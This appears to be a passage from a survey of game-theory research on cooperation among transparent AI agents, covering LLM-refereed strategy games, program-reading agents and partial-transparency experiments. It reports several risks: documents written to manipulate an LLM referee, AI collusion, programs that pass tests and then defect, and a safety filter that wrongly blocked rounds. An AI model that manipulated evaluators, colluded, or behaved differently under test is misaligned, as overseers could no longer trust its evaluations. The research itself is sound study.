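In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested six recent models on four dilemmas, including the Prisoner's Dilemma with Howard's payoffs. In a single game without any added mechanism, the models defected throughout. Repeating the game made cooperation possible, but much less so when partners kept changing. Contracts and mediators worked best. A mediator moves on behalf of the players who delegate to it, following a plan that everyone can read in advance, so it closely resembles the commitment devices of Kalai and colleagues.

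| | Code hidden | Code readable |
|---|---|---|
| A single game | The models defect (Tewolde and colleagues) | None of these three studies |
| A repeated game | Cooperative strategies usually win from an equal start (Zúñiga Bolívar) | Programs drift towards Tit for Tat (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner) |

The bottom row suggests that models don't need readable code to cooperate in a repeated game. The empty cell matters most for transparency, because the prospect of another move or another match couldn't explain any cooperation there.

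### Policies written as code

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, independently arrived at a similar design while working on a different problem. Agents that learn together keep changing, so each has to guess what the others are now doing. It would be easier to give each agent the others' policies, the rules by which they act, but a modern policy is usually a neural network with millions of parameters. A network that took another as input would have to be larger still, and the other would then have to grow to read it. Shuffling a network's hidden units also rearranges its list of parameters without changing its behaviour, so the list is a poor description of what the agent does.

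Lin and colleagues solve this by writing the policies as code and having a language model, o4-mini, read them. The agents take turns. While one agent's program stays fixed, the model reads it and writes a program for the other agent in response. It then revises that program using error messages and the results of trial games. They present this as a relaxation of approaches like FairBot's, with the model's judgement replacing a formal proof.

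Only the model that writes a program sees the opponent's code. The finished program doesn't take the opponent's program as input, although the title suggests that it does. The deceptive Coin Game program has the same arrangement, and the same weakness if the opponent changes afterwards.

The tasks are three small coordination games and a foraging game, and the agents share the same interests in all of them. In the Climbing Game both players receive the number in the chosen cell:

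| | Column plays 0 | Column plays 1 | Column plays 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row plays 0 | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| Row plays 1 | −30 | 7 | 0 |
| Row plays 2 | 0 | 6 | 5 |

The best payoff, 11, is obvious, but aiming for it is risky. If Column chose at random, Row would lose 6⅓ on average by playing 0 and gain 3⅔ by playing 2, so a cautious learner tends to settle for less. Row can remove the risk by reading Column's program. The agents reached the payoff of 11 immediately, and they also found the best outcome in the other two coordination games.

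The final programs are very short. Each always plays 0 and includes a comment for the other agent's model to read, such as "I am committing to cooperation. Please match me." The comments aren't binding, but neither agent has a reason to mislead the other. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, the same programs would be unconditional cooperators, with the comments as their green beards. Lin and colleagues justify sharing raw code only where agents have no incentive to deceive, or where a single system plays both sides of a game of pure conflict.

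Results were weaker in the foraging game, where two agents on a five-by-five grid had to stand next to the same piece of food and pick it up together. Some trial games came close to the best possible score, but the average score varied widely and fell in the later stages, and some programs crashed. Lin and colleagues kept the pair from the sixteenth revision, which had scored highest.

In games of pure conflict, models use the same kind of reading to beat the opponent. In *Code-Space Response Oracles*, Hennes, Li and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro write programs to play matches of 1,000 throws of rock-paper-scissors, with each program written as a reply to the model's earlier ones. They then played the resulting programs against 43 that people had written for past competitions. When the model saw the earlier programs' code and could revise its reply, its programs beat the human-written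 ones by an average of 160 points a match. When it saw only a summary of what the earlier programs did, the average margin was 99 points.

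## The Open-Strategy Dictator Game

If a language model can read a program and predict what it will do, an entrant hardly needs to write a program. A few lines of code could send the opponent's text to a model and act on the model's summary. The strategies in Michael Glass's study *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (August 2026) contain no code at all. Each is a short document in plain English that everyone can read, and a language model acting as referee works out what each document implies for each opponent.

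Glass introduces the game with two species that meet in deep space. They are unlikely to have reached spaceflight within a century of each other, so one of them will hold almost all the power. The stronger species can study the weaker one's culture and how it makes decisions before choosing whether to trade or plunder. But it may later meet a still stronger species that will study it in the same way.

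Economists have used the dictator game since the 1980s to study fairness. One player, the dictator, divides a sum, and the recipient has no say. In Glass's version, the dictator has 60 units and either shares, so that both get 30, or takes everything. The referee receives the rules and both players' documents, follows the dictator's, and answers SHARE or TAKE. Each strategy plays both roles against every strategy, including a copy of itself, so nine strategies require 81 decisions.

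### What a share costs

A player who receives *v* units gets a utility of

*u*(*v*) = ln(1 + *v*),

where ln is the natural logarithm. Each extra unit therefore adds less than the one before. Receiving nothing is worth 0, 30 units are worth 3.43 and 60 units are worth 4.11. A dictator who shares gives up 0.68, and the recipient gains 3.43, which is 5.07 times as much. A strategy can afford to share with five more opponents if this persuades just one more dictator to share with it.

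When we add up the two roles, each meeting between two strategies turns out to be a Prisoner's Dilemma:

| | Column shares | Column takes |
|---|---|---|
| Row shares | 6.87, 6.87 | 3.43, 7.55 |
| Row takes | 7.55, 3.43 | 4.11, 4.11 |

With Howard's payoffs, the other player gains only twice what a cooperator gives up. Conditional cooperation offers a much larger gain relative to the sacrifice in this game, so its success should be less surprising.

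### Nine documents

The nine documents total about 500 words. The shortest are "I always SHARE" and "I always TAKE". A strategy that takes every time and receives nothing scores 37.00. Each share a strategy gives lowers its score by 0.68, and each share it receives raises its score by 3.43.

| Strategy | Shares with | Shares given | Shares received | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror | Anyone who would share with it | 8 | 8 | 59.06 |
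| Cooperation coalition | Cooperators who don't share with the selfish | 3 | 7 | 59.01 |
| Chivalry | Anyone who would share with an unconditional sharer | 5 | 7 | 57.65 |
| Conditional cooperator | Cooperators who share only with those who reciprocate | 7 | 7 | 56.30 |
| Anti-exploiter | Anyone whose document seems kind, cooperative or generous | 8 | 7 | 55.62 |
| Universalizability | Anyone whose copies would share with each other | 8 | 7 | 55.62 |
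| Intelligence | Anyone whose rule depends on the recipient in a way that is hard to program without AI | 7 | 6 | 52.86 |
| Generous | Everyone | 9 | 5 | 48.08 |
| Selfish | No one | 0 | 1 | 40.43 |

Two of the names are confusing. Mirror is unrelated to Howard's self-recogniser, MIRROR, and is closer to Danielson's conditional cooperator. The strategy that Glass calls Conditional cooperator takes from Generous, as Danielson's *reciprocal* cooperator would. In *Round 18*, a transcript from an earlier trial of the game, the referee explains this by saying that Generous doesn't count as a conditional cooperator because it shares even with those who would never reciprocate.

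In Danielson's tournament, the robot that exploited the harmless finished ahead of the one that didn't. Here the order is reversed because of Chivalry. Conditional cooperator gains 0.68 by taking from Generous, but it loses 3.43 because Chivalry takes from anyone who would do that. It does as well as Mirror in every other meeting, so it finishes 2.76 behind Mirror. Gauthier objected that Danielson's winner was a moral monster. In this pool, a single entrant that punishes exploiting the harmless is enough to make it unprofitable.

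### Why always sharing and always taking both do badly

Mirror weakly dominates Generous. It earns the same as Generous against five of the nine strategies, and more against Cooperation coalition, Conditional cooperator, Intelligence and Selfish. All four take from Generous, but the first three share with Mirror, and Mirror keeps its own 60 units against Selfish.

Mirror doesn't dominate Selfish, however, because it gets only 6.87 from Generous, while Selfish gets 7.55. Only Cooperation coalition weakly dominates Selfish. It also takes from Generous, so it does no worse there, and it earns more against six of the nine strategies. An always-selfish author would do at least as well by being selective about whom to take from.

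Only Mirror, Cooperation coalition and Chivalry are not weakly dominated. A population of only Selfish is still a Nash equilibrium, but Glass argues that authors wouldn't all submit Selfish. They choose before they know what others will submit, and if they give every strategy in the pool some chance of appearing, however small, a weakly dominated strategy has a lower expected score than any strategy that dominates it.

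That argument depends on which documents are in the pool. If the pool includes every possible document, no strategy is even weakly dominant, because someone can always write an opponent that singles it out, as with PrudentBot.

### Punishing the generous or protecting them

Only Generous shares with Selfish, and what it gives is all that Selfish earns above the baseline of 37.00. Glass uses the term "second-order norms" for rules about how to treat someone based on how they treat third parties. Cooperation coalition and Chivalry follow opposite second-order norms.

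Cooperation coalition takes from anyone who would share with an exploiter. This harsh policy is meant to leave defectors with nobody to exploit, the same purpose Danielson claimed for the reciprocal cooperator. Glass proves that if a strategy like the coalition joins a group of conditional cooperators who share with each other and with it, an unconditional cooperator earns at least 3.43 less than each of them.

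Chivalry's document begins "I will treat my opponent as they would treat an innocent." Chivalry considers how the recipient, as dictator, would treat someone who always shares, then treats the recipient the same way. In *Round 24*, a transcript from the main tournament, it shares with Generous. An exploiter saves 0.68 on each unconditional sharer it takes from but loses 3.43 for each strategy like Chivalry, so exploitation yields a net gain only if unconditional sharers outnumber strategies like Chivalry by more than five to one.

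The coalition takes from Generous, so Chivalry takes from the coalition. Under the coalition's document, any strategy that won't share with it is selfish, and in *Round 20* the coalition keeps all 60 units when it meets Chivalry. Each earns 4.11 from their two rounds instead of 6.87, although both share with Mirror and punish Selfish. Glass suggests that first contact might fail this way, when two enforcers of almost the same moral code each correctly see the other as breaking it. Part of the damage occurs because dictators can give only half or nothing. If they could give an amount in between, they could express disapproval at less than a tenth of the cost.

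The study's formal definitions class a strategy as an exploiter if it takes from anyone who shares with it. Cooperation coalition does this to four of the other entrants, so it is an exploiter. But it shares with its own copy, which is also an exploiter, and so doesn't meet the formal definition of the norm it is supposed to illustrate. To avoid this, the definition would have to separate exploitation from deserved punishment, and the coalition and Chivalry draw that line differently.

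### Who wins in a different pool

Mirror finishes first because of this feud. In five meetings where Mirror shares, the coalition takes instead. This saves the coalition 3.38 but loses it Chivalry's share, worth 3.43, so Mirror finishes 0.05 ahead. The published decisions are enough to work out what would happen in slightly different pools.

| Pool | Winner | Mirror |
|---|---|---|
| All nine strategies | Mirror, 59.06 | First |
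| Without Chivalry | Cooperation coalition, 54.89 | Third, 52.19 |
| Without Cooperation coalition | Chivalry, 53.54 | Joint second, 52.19 |
| All nine and a second Generous | Cooperation coalition, 66.55 | Second, 65.92 |

Glass chose the nine strategies as representative types and says that any claim about dominance is relative to them. So the leaderboard is poor evidence that Mirror is the best policy. It is better evidence that Generous and Selfish do badly, since they come last and second to last in all four of these pools.

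### Two stable populations

To find out which strategies would become common, Glass repeatedly recalculates each strategy's share of a population:

new share of strategy *i* = e^(*βR*ᵢ) / (sum of e^(*βR*ⱼ) over all strategies *j*).

Here *R*ᵢ is strategy *i*'s average payoff per meeting with the current population, and *β* is how strongly payoffs affect the shares. Unlike replicator dynamics, this rule leaves every strategy with at least a tiny share. When *β* is 1, the shares stay fairly even, from 19.8 per cent for Mirror to 1.6 per cent for Selfish. When *β* is 20, small differences in payoff have a large effect on the shares, and the population settles into one of two forms. Glass ran the calculation from 2,000 random starting mixtures.

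| | Enforcement | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| Starting mixtures that lead to it | 79.6% | 20.4% |
| Mirror | One third | 30.0% |
| Cooperation coalition | One third | 0.8% |
| Conditional cooperator | One third | Almost none |
| Chivalry | Almost none | 18.8% |
| Anti-exploiter, Universalizability and Generous | Almost none | 16.8% each |

Which population arises matters greatly for Generous but has almost no effect on total welfare, since the members of each population share with each other. Protection lowers total welfare by 0.3 per cent, because the few remaining coalition players still fight Chivalry and take from its allies.

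Enforcement usually wins because it earns more at the start. When all nine strategies are equally common, the coalition averages 6.56 per meeting and Chivalry 6.41. With *β* at 20, this small gap makes the coalition twenty times as common as Chivalry after one step, before Chivalry's punishment can have much effect. Protection wins only if Chivalry's starting share exceeds roughly 10 per cent plus 1.3 times the coalition's share. If the coalition starts at 10 per cent, Chivalry needs about 23 per cent.

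Surprisingly, a large starting share of Conditional cooperator also helps protection. Conditional cooperator shares with Chivalry, but Chivalry takes from Conditional cooperator because it mistreats Generous. Chivalry therefore does well while Conditional cooperator lasts, and Conditional cooperator has almost disappeared in the resulting population.

Of all possible mixtures of these nine documents, 79.6 per cent lead to enforcement. Nobody knows which mixtures are likely, so we shouldn't read this figure as the chance that enforcement would arise among real agents.

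### When the stakes or the utilities change

Protection against coalition players also depends on the size of the endowment. If one coalition player joins an equal mix of the game's five main strategies, it gives four fewer shares than a strategy that shares with all five, but it loses the share from Chivalry. It is therefore kept out only if receiving one share is worth more than giving up four, which requires an endowment above about 25.6 units. With a smaller endowment, enforcement is the only stable outcome.

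Cooperation of either kind needs diminishing returns. If 60 units were worth exactly twice as much as 30, the dictator would lose as much by sharing as the recipient gained. Mirror, Cooperation coalition, Chivalry and Selfish would then each end up with a quarter of the population. If 60 units were worth more than twice as much as 30, Selfish would take over.

Glass accepts that every cooperative conclusion depends on this assumption of diminishing returns, including those about how humans and AI systems might treat each other. A civilisation or AI system with goals it can satisfy may well have diminishing returns, but one that can always put more resources to equally good use would not.

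### What an altruist should submit

So far each author has wanted a high score. Glass then lets authors care about everyone's payoffs, with a weight *λ* that runs from 0 for pure self-interest to 1 for concern only for total welfare. Sharing with a recipient who will never share back lowers the author's own payoff by 0.68 and raises total welfare by 2.76, the recipient's gain minus the author's loss. The weighted loss is (1 − *λ*) × 0.68 and the weighted benefit is *λ* × 2.76, so sharing is worthwhile when *λ* is above 0.197. An author who gives even a fifth of the weight to total welfare would seem to have a reason to submit Generous.

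This ignores how other authors respond. Total welfare also includes rounds in which the altruist takes no part, which a lone altruist can do little to affect. But altruists who face the same problem with the same information will probably choose the same strategy. Glass therefore treats them as a bloc, has them all submit the same strategy, lets the other authors adjust, and measures total welfare.

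Generous comes eighth out of nine, ahead of only Selfish, whether the bloc makes up 5 per cent of authors or half. It attracts strategies that exploit it and does nothing to deter them. Cooperation coalition comes first every time, with Chivalry and Mirror almost level. Conditional cooperator does worse as the bloc grows, because the self-interested authors respond by submitting Chivalry, which takes from it.

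Altruistic authors can even make Generous rarer. Replacing about 11 per cent of a self-interested population with authors who care only about total welfare is enough to make the protection outcome unstable. That leaves the enforcement outcome, in which Generous nearly disappears. Generous can survive again if no author is purely self-interested, because several fully cooperative populations are then equally good.

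Glass takes these results as support for functional decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares set out in 2017. Under this theory, an agent should choose as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure is used. If you instead consider one decision and hold all others fixed, taking always earns the dictator 0.68 more, and sharing always raises total welfare by 2.76. Someone who reasons causally about each decision would therefore always take if selfish and always share if altruistic, and both policies do badly.

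But the authors choose documents rather than single decisions. An author's choice of document causally affects what the referee decides when that author is the recipient, so a causal reasoner also has good reason to submit Mirror, just as one had reason to submit a self-recogniser to Howard's tournament. Functional decision theory matters more in the bloc, where one altruist's choice doesn't cause the others'. Even there it may not be needed, because Glass finds that altruists who choose individually also settle on conditional strategies when the population contains self-interested authors.

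### The referee's part in the result

Claude Opus 4.6 made the original 81 decisions. GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with 79 of them (97.5 per cent) and Claude Fable 5 with 78 (96.3 per cent). Fable's safety filter wrongly blocked eight rounds that involved Chivalry's document, so Claude Opus 4.8 decided those. The agreement is impressive, though 18 of the decisions needed no interpretation because the dictator was Generous or Selfish.

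The few disagreements also matter more than their number suggests. There are five, all on second-order questions, and reversing any one of three would change the top of the leaderboard:

- If Chivalry shared with Conditional cooperator, Conditional cooperator would win with 59.73.
- If Cooperation coalition shared with Anti-exploiter, Anti-exploiter would tie with Mirror for first place.
- If Cooperation coalition shared with Universalizability, Universalizability would tie with Mirror in the same way.

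The models agree about something that the documents leave open. When Mirror meets its own copy, sharing and taking are both consistent, as they were for two imitators. Glass prints one decision in which this comes up, with Mirror as dictator and Universalizability as recipient. The referee reasoned like this:

1. Mirror has to do what Universalizability would do to it.
2. Universalizability would ask whether copies of Mirror share with each other.
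3. That question goes round in a circle, but Mirror is a reciprocal strategy, like Tit for Tat, and "is cooperative in nature".
4. Copies of Mirror would therefore share, so Universalizability would share with Mirror, and Mirror shares.

Glass admits that logic doesn't force the third step and defends it by arguing from what whoever wrote the document must have meant. A reciprocal strategy that took from its own copies would punish the opponents it was written to reward. This is a sensible way to read a person's promise, but Mirror's document, unlike DupocBot and Oesterheld's grounded program, contains no means of reaching cooperation with a copy, so the referee has to supply one.

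A referee that resolved the circularity the other way would make Mirror take from its own copy. Universalizability would then take from Mirror, and Mirror would take from it in return. Even if nothing else changed, Mirror's score would drop to 53.54, fifth place. The agreement between models makes this less likely, but it doesn't show that other readers would choose sharing, since all three models have presumably read a lot about Tit for Tat.

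### The cost of a misread document

If a referee wrongly decides that a recipient doesn't deserve a share, the dictator saves 0.68 and the recipient loses 3.43. An author therefore gains more by making good intentions clear in the document than by working out exactly whom to take from. Glass calls a document legible if other strategies classify it as its behaviour warrants. DupocBot also depends on legibility, but a program is legible to it only if a short enough proof exists. A language model can handle paraphrase but sometimes misjudges.

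Intelligence is the best example. In *Round 72*, the referee applies Cooperation coalition's rule to Intelligence and notices that a strategy could analyse its opponent in a complicated way, always take, and still pass Intelligence's test and get a share. The referee therefore classes Intelligence as overly generous and takes all 60 units.

In the earlier trial, Claude Sonnet 4.5 compared almost the same two documents and came to the opposite conclusion. In *Round 22*, it reasoned that a truly selfish strategy would probably be a simple script, which would fail the test, so it divided the endowment equally. It also gave Anti-exploiter an equal share in *Round 8*, whereas the later referee took everything. The earlier trial allowed any division of the 60 units and its wording differed a little, so the change of model may not be the only cause.

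Neither reading of Intelligence is absurd. Intelligence, Anti-exploiter and Universalizability all take from Selfish, so the coalition punishes them for what they might do to an exploiter who isn't in the pool. The coalition's judgement depends on which exploiters the referee happens to imagine.

Entrants also wrote their documents in good faith. The rules banned secret signals, so nobody could submit a group of documents that used a phrase to recognise each other and shared only within the group. When the game was announced, one reader objected that the best strategy would be text that manipulates the referee. Reviewers read the entries and rejected obvious attempts, but subtler persuasion is harder to rule out when the same model has to read one document while obeying another.

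In the game, nobody can publish one document and act on another, because the referee applies the text that everyone has read. Glass lists this certainty among the game's simplifications, along with the single encounter and the choice between only two moves. Outside the game, a civilisation or an AI system doesn't hand over a document that binds it. The stronger side has to investigate the other, which may be behaving well because it is being investigated.

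## Worlds in which agents see each other only in part

An agent that investigates another usually ends up with some doubt. In the worlds described so far, programs or referees could read all of an agent's text, so there was no doubt about what it said. In November 2026 Duclaux and colleagues, whose computer-checked proofs settled how DupocBot and CupodBot play each other, varied how much programs could see of each other, from nothing to everything, and recorded when cooperation begins. They worry that AI systems will collude, so they consider mutual cooperation the bad outcome, but the game theory is the same.

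In their Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player 2 and mutual defection gives each 0. A lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets −1. Cooperating lowers the cooperator's own payoff by 1, as it does with Howard's payoffs, but raises the other player's by 3 rather than Howard's 2.

### Eight programs that can read everything

The study began with full transparency and eight programs. CooperateBot always cooperates, DefectBot always defects, and most of the others check how their opponent would play against one or both of them.

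| Program | When it cooperates | Average payoff if all eight are equally common |
|---|---|---|
| DupocBot | It finds a short enough proof that the opponent cooperates with it | 1.88 |
| TitForTatBot | The opponent cooperates with CooperateBot | 1.63 |
| OBot | The opponent cooperates with both CooperateBot and DefectBot | 1.38 |
| CooperateBot | Always | 0.88 |
| EBot | The opponent defects against DefectBot, and cooperates with CooperateBot or with a program that copies its move | 0.88 |
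| CupodBot | It finds no short enough proof that the opponent defects against it | 0.88 |
| DefectBot | Never | 0.75 |
| DBot | The opponent defects against DefectBot | 0 |

TitForTatBot has no history to react to, despite its name. It uses the shortcut that was popular in the 2013 tournament. OBot, EBot and DBot also come from that tournament. DBot comes last partly because it cooperates with DefectBot, which passes DBot's test by defecting against its own copy.

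Mutual defection is still an equilibrium. A mixture of CooperateBot, OBot and EBot is another, in which both players cooperate in 11 games out of 18. Mixtures of DupocBot, CooperateBot and TitForTatBot, which all cooperate with each other, also form a range of fully cooperative equilibria.

Every fully cooperative equilibrium gives DupocBot at least a ninth of the weight. The limit comes from what two outsiders would earn:

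- DefectBot gets 3 from CooperateBot and nothing from the other two. If CooperateBot had more than two thirds of the weight, DefectBot would average more than the 2 that cooperators earn.
- OBot gets 2 from CooperateBot, 3 from TitForTatBot and nothing from DupocBot. When CooperateBot has its full two thirds, OBot already averages 1⅓, so TitForTatBot can have at most two ninths.

That leaves one ninth for DupocBot. With less CooperateBot in the mixture, DupocBot needs more than a ninth.

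To see which equilibrium a population would reach, Duclaux and colleagues drew 1,000 starting mixtures at random and applied replicator dynamics. All 1,000 populations reached full cooperation. DupocBot survived in every one, with a final share between 15 and 100 per cent. CooperateBot and TitForTatBot also survived in 955 of them.

Mutual defection is only a weak equilibrium. Like Howard's self-recogniser, DupocBot can spread among defectors from any starting share, but it spreads very slowly when it is rare. Starting from a share of one in a million, it takes roughly 500,000 units of the model's time to reach a large share.

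### Changing the entrants

This slowness explains most of the failures after the researchers added two "troll" programs to the pool. Each troll cooperates with everyone except one target, which for DupocTrollBot is DupocBot. Full cooperation now emerged in 97.5 per cent of the 1,000 populations, and 23 of the other 25 were still at full defection after a billion units of time.

DupocTrollBot never earns more than CooperateBot does against the same opponent, and it can't survive among defectors. But while it survives, DefectBot earns 3 against it and DupocBot earns 0. DupocBot can be extremely rare by the time DupocTrollBot is gone. In the populations that never recovered, DupocBot's share must have fallen below about one in two billion, so it would have died out in most real populations.

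When they also added CIMCIC, another program that cooperates on finding a proof, all 1,000 populations cooperated again. The troll doesn't recognise CIMCIC as a target. Two CIMCICs are also an equilibrium without DupocBot, so the minimum of one ninth no longer applies. DupocBot was indispensable before because it was the only one of the eight programs that cooperated with its own copy and couldn't be exploited by any of the others.

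Two of the pairings among the original eight, DupocBot against DBot and against EBot, are undecided. The results above assume that DupocBot finds no short enough proof and defects, which gives it a payoff of 3 against each. If it does find a proof, it cooperates and gets 2. When the simulation was run with that assumption, DupocBot's share of the population grew more slowly at first, and 95.9 per cent of populations reached full cooperation. The other 41 populations were still at full defection when the simulation ended.

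### Acting on a belief

Under partial transparency, a program receives only a belief, which here assigns a probability to each of the eight programs. The program uses it as follows:

1. It works out what it would do against each of the eight if it were certain of facing that one.
2. It adds up the probabilities of those it would cooperate with.
3. It cooperates if the total is at least its caution level, a number between 0 and 1 that is the same for all the programs.

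The beliefs depend on how much the programs resemble each other. If the opponent is TitForTatBot, the belief gives TitForTatBot the most weight, and gives each of the others less weight the more it differs. Duclaux and colleagues measured difference in two ways. The behavioural measure counts the opponents against which two programs make different moves, and the syntactic measure counts the edits needed to turn one program's code into the other's, relative to the length of the longer one. In both cases, a program at distance *d* from the true opponent gets a weight proportional to

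e^(−*d*/*T*),

where *T* controls how blurred the picture is. As *T* approaches zero, all the weight goes to the true opponent. When *T* is infinite, all eight get the same weight whatever the opponent is.

Transparency is then the average fraction of the initial uncertainty about the opponent's identity that a hint drawn from this distribution removes. Identifying one of eight equally likely programs takes three bits of information. At a transparency of 0.48, a hint supplies an average of 1.44 of those bits, which leaves about as much uncertainty as a choice among three equally likely programs.

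At that level, the behavioural measure produces this belief about TitForTatBot, calculated from the published outcomes:

| Program | Probability when the opponent is TitForTatBot | Would DupocBot cooperate with it? |
|---|---|---|
| TitForTatBot | 65% | Yes |
| DupocBot | 11% | Yes |
| EBot | 11% | No |
| CooperateBot | 4% | Yes |
| DBot | 4% | No |
| OBot | 2% | No |
| CupodBot | 2% | No |
| DefectBot | 1% | No |

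The programs that DupocBot would cooperate with have a combined probability of just over 0.8. DupocBot therefore cooperates if its caution level is 0.8 and defects if it is 0.9.

When DupocBot acts on a belief about its opponent, it loses its best property, that no opponent can exploit it. The proofs it finds are still valid, but they are about programs it may not be facing. If it faced a defector and its belief gave enough weight to cooperators, DupocBot would cooperate and get −1.

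### Where cooperation begins

The researchers raised transparency from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01 at each caution level. They listed the equilibria at each step and simulated populations from random starting mixtures. Full cooperation first became an equilibrium at these levels:

| Caution level | Transparency needed, behavioural signal | Transparency needed, syntactic signal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
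| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Every simulated population reached full cooperation at or above that level, and none did below it. For example, with the behavioural signal and a caution level of 0.8, every population defected at 0.47 and cooperated at 0.48.

The result in the bottom row holds almost by construction. Until transparency is complete, the belief assigns some probability to every program, including DefectBot, so a program that requires certainty never cooperates unless it would cooperate with all eight programs.

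The published outcomes are enough to work out the cause of the jump at 0.48. At 0.47, the belief about TitForTatBot assigns slightly less than 80 per cent probability to programs that DupocBot would cooperate with, so DupocBot defects. TitForTatBot still sees DupocBot as trustworthy and cooperates, so a DupocBot that enters a population of TitForTatBots gets 3 from each of them, while they get 2 from each other. At 0.48, that probability passes 80 per cent, DupocBot cooperates too, and two TitForTatBots become an equilibrium.

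DupocBot contributes nothing to this equilibrium. At a transparency of 0.48, two DupocBots still defect against each other, because each one's belief about the other assigns a probability of only about 73 per cent to programs that DupocBot would cooperate with. They start cooperating only when transparency reaches about 0.58.

TitForTatBot does not need DupocBot because the blurring protects it from OBot. Under full transparency, OBot passes TitForTatBot's test and then defects. But OBot behaves like DefectBot against seven of the eight programs, so at 0.48 the belief about OBot puts a quarter of its weight on DefectBot. TitForTatBot is then less than 80 per cent sure of facing a program it would cooperate with, and it defects. At a caution level of 0.7 it cooperates, and OBot can exploit it again. Cooperation then starts only when two DupocBots cooperate, at 0.44.

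Gauthier's condition for constraint to benefit an agent also depended on how common cooperators were, whereas in these experiments the starting mixture made no difference on either side of the jump. In Gauthier's account, people sometimes misjudge each other. Here, two programs of given types always receive the same beliefs about each other, so each either always trusts the other or never does. Once TitForTatBots always trust their own copies and never trust a defector, they can grow from any share of the population.

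However, cooperation didn't always increase with transparency. With the behavioural signal, there were three narrow ranges of transparency below the threshold where populations never settled. They cycled among CupodBot, DupocBot, EBot and TitForTatBot, and both players cooperated in about a fifth of games. If the undecided proofs exist, there is no longer a single threshold. At the higher caution levels, cooperation then becomes possible over some ranges of low transparency, disappears as transparency rises, and returns as it rises further.

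### When seeing more changes nothing

Whether an agent sees what the other will do matters more than how much it sees. Duclaux and colleagues prove this with a theorem about what they call undetectable deviations. A player has undetectable deviations if, for any program they submit and any belief it receives, they could substitute a program that looks the same to the opponent but makes any move they choose. If both players have them and neither randomises, the only equilibrium outcomes are those of the original game without transparency.

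The proof is short. Suppose two programs are in equilibrium, and suppose that Row's move isn't the best reply to Column's.

- Row could submit another program that looks the same to Column and makes the best reply.
- Column's program would receive the same belief as before, so it would make the same move.
- Row's new program would also receive the same belief as the old one, because that belief depends only on Column's program, which hasn't changed. It would therefore make the better move as planned.
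- Row would gain by switching, so the two programs weren't in equilibrium after all.

The same argument applies to Column, so each move must be a best reply to the other. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, only mutual defection meets this condition. Two programs that always defect are an equilibrium however much they see of each other.

Suppose Column learns who wrote Row's program, how long it is and every comment in it. These details are all green beards, and they don't help Column if Row could have submitted a defector with the same author, length and comments. The same applies if Column sees how Row's program behaves on a list of tests, because Row could submit a program that passes them all and defects in the real game. The tests can sustain cooperation only if the program can't distinguish the real game from a test.

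A related paper in economics, *Evolution of Preferences* (Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya, 2007), studies populations in which people act on preferences that may differ from the payoffs that determine their success. It shows that any stable outcome must be efficient if people can see each other's preferences, and must be a Nash equilibrium of the original game if they can't.

The theorem doesn't imply that agents will cooperate whenever deviations are detectable. In the experiments, no two of the eight programs produce the same belief, so every deviation is detectable at any transparency above zero. Yet full cooperation required a transparency of at least 0.07, and often much more.

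This gap exists because the programs don't use everything they receive. At a transparency of 0.01, the belief about TitForTatBot is almost flat, but it still differs slightly from the belief about any other program. A program could be written to cooperate only when it receives exactly the belief that its own copy would produce. It would be a self-recogniser that reads beliefs instead of text, and two copies of it would form an equilibrium at 0.01. None of the eight programs works this way, so the thresholds depend on the rule of adding up probabilities and comparing the total with a caution level, as well as on how much the agents can see.

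### Learning in small steps

In the experiments so far, someone wrote each program and selection changed only how common it was. AI systems usually learn by making small adjustments to large sets of numbers. Todorov, ten Napel and Müller (2026), in *Parametric Open Source Games*, studied a simple version of this in which each player adjusts a single number. A player's chance of cooperating depends on both players' numbers:

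chance of cooperating = 1 / (1 + e^(−(own number + *γ* × other's number))).

The coupling, *γ*, is how strongly a player responds to the other's number compared with its own. When it is zero, neither player responds to the other's number. Each player repeatedly changes its own number a little in whichever direction raises its own payoff. The numbers must stay between −5 and 5.

Suppose both numbers start at zero, so that each player cooperates half the time. If Row raises its number slightly, Row's chance of cooperating rises, and Column's rises *γ* times as much. With the payoffs of Duclaux and colleagues, Row loses 1 for each unit by which its own chance rises and gains 3 for each unit by which Column's does. Row therefore gains by raising its number if 3*γ* is greater than 1, that is, if the coupling is above one third. With Howard's payoffs, the coupling must be above one half.

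The general threshold is

*γ** = (*T* + *P* − *R* − *S*) / (*R* + *T* − *P* − *S*),

where *R* is the payoff for mutual cooperation, *P* for mutual defection, *T* for defecting alone and *S* for cooperating alone. For the Prisoner's Dilemma that Todorov and colleagues used, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, this gives three sevenths. They tested a hundred values of the coupling in four games, with 20 random starts near zero for each value. Learning switched from defection to cooperation close to the predicted points.

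The formula describes only the first small steps. Even with a coupling of 0.7, well above three sevenths, full cooperation isn't an equilibrium. Suppose both players' numbers have reached 5 and Row lowers its own to about −4.7. Row then cooperates 23 per cent of the time, while Column, still at 5, cooperates 85 per cent of the time. Row's payoff rises from 3 to almost 4. A learner that takes small steps may never find this deviation, but a designer who can choose any number would.

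With a coupling of 1.5, the deviation no longer benefits the player, and full cooperation is an equilibrium. But a player at −5 who meets a player at 5 then cooperates 92 per cent of the time, whether or not that is in its interest, so nobody can submit the equivalent of DefectBot against such an opponent. Duclaux and colleagues, by contrast, always allow a program to ignore what it sees.

To test whether selfish learners would develop the coupling themselves, Todorov and colleagues replaced the fixed formula with a small neural network and let the players learn how strongly to respond to each other. Players that started with a coupling of 1.5 reached high joint payoffs. Players that started with no response to either number didn't reliably find cooperation, although the network could represent it. This suggests that responsiveness can survive selfish learning if somebody builds it in first,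 at least in games this small.

### What eight programs can and cannot show

Some of these results don't depend on the particular entrants. The theorem on undetectable deviations covers every pool that meets its condition. Two DupocBots with large enough proof limits are an equilibrium under full transparency whatever other programs enter, because no program can get more than 2 from an opponent it can't exploit. The figure of one ninth, the success rates and the thresholds, however, describe only one particular pool.

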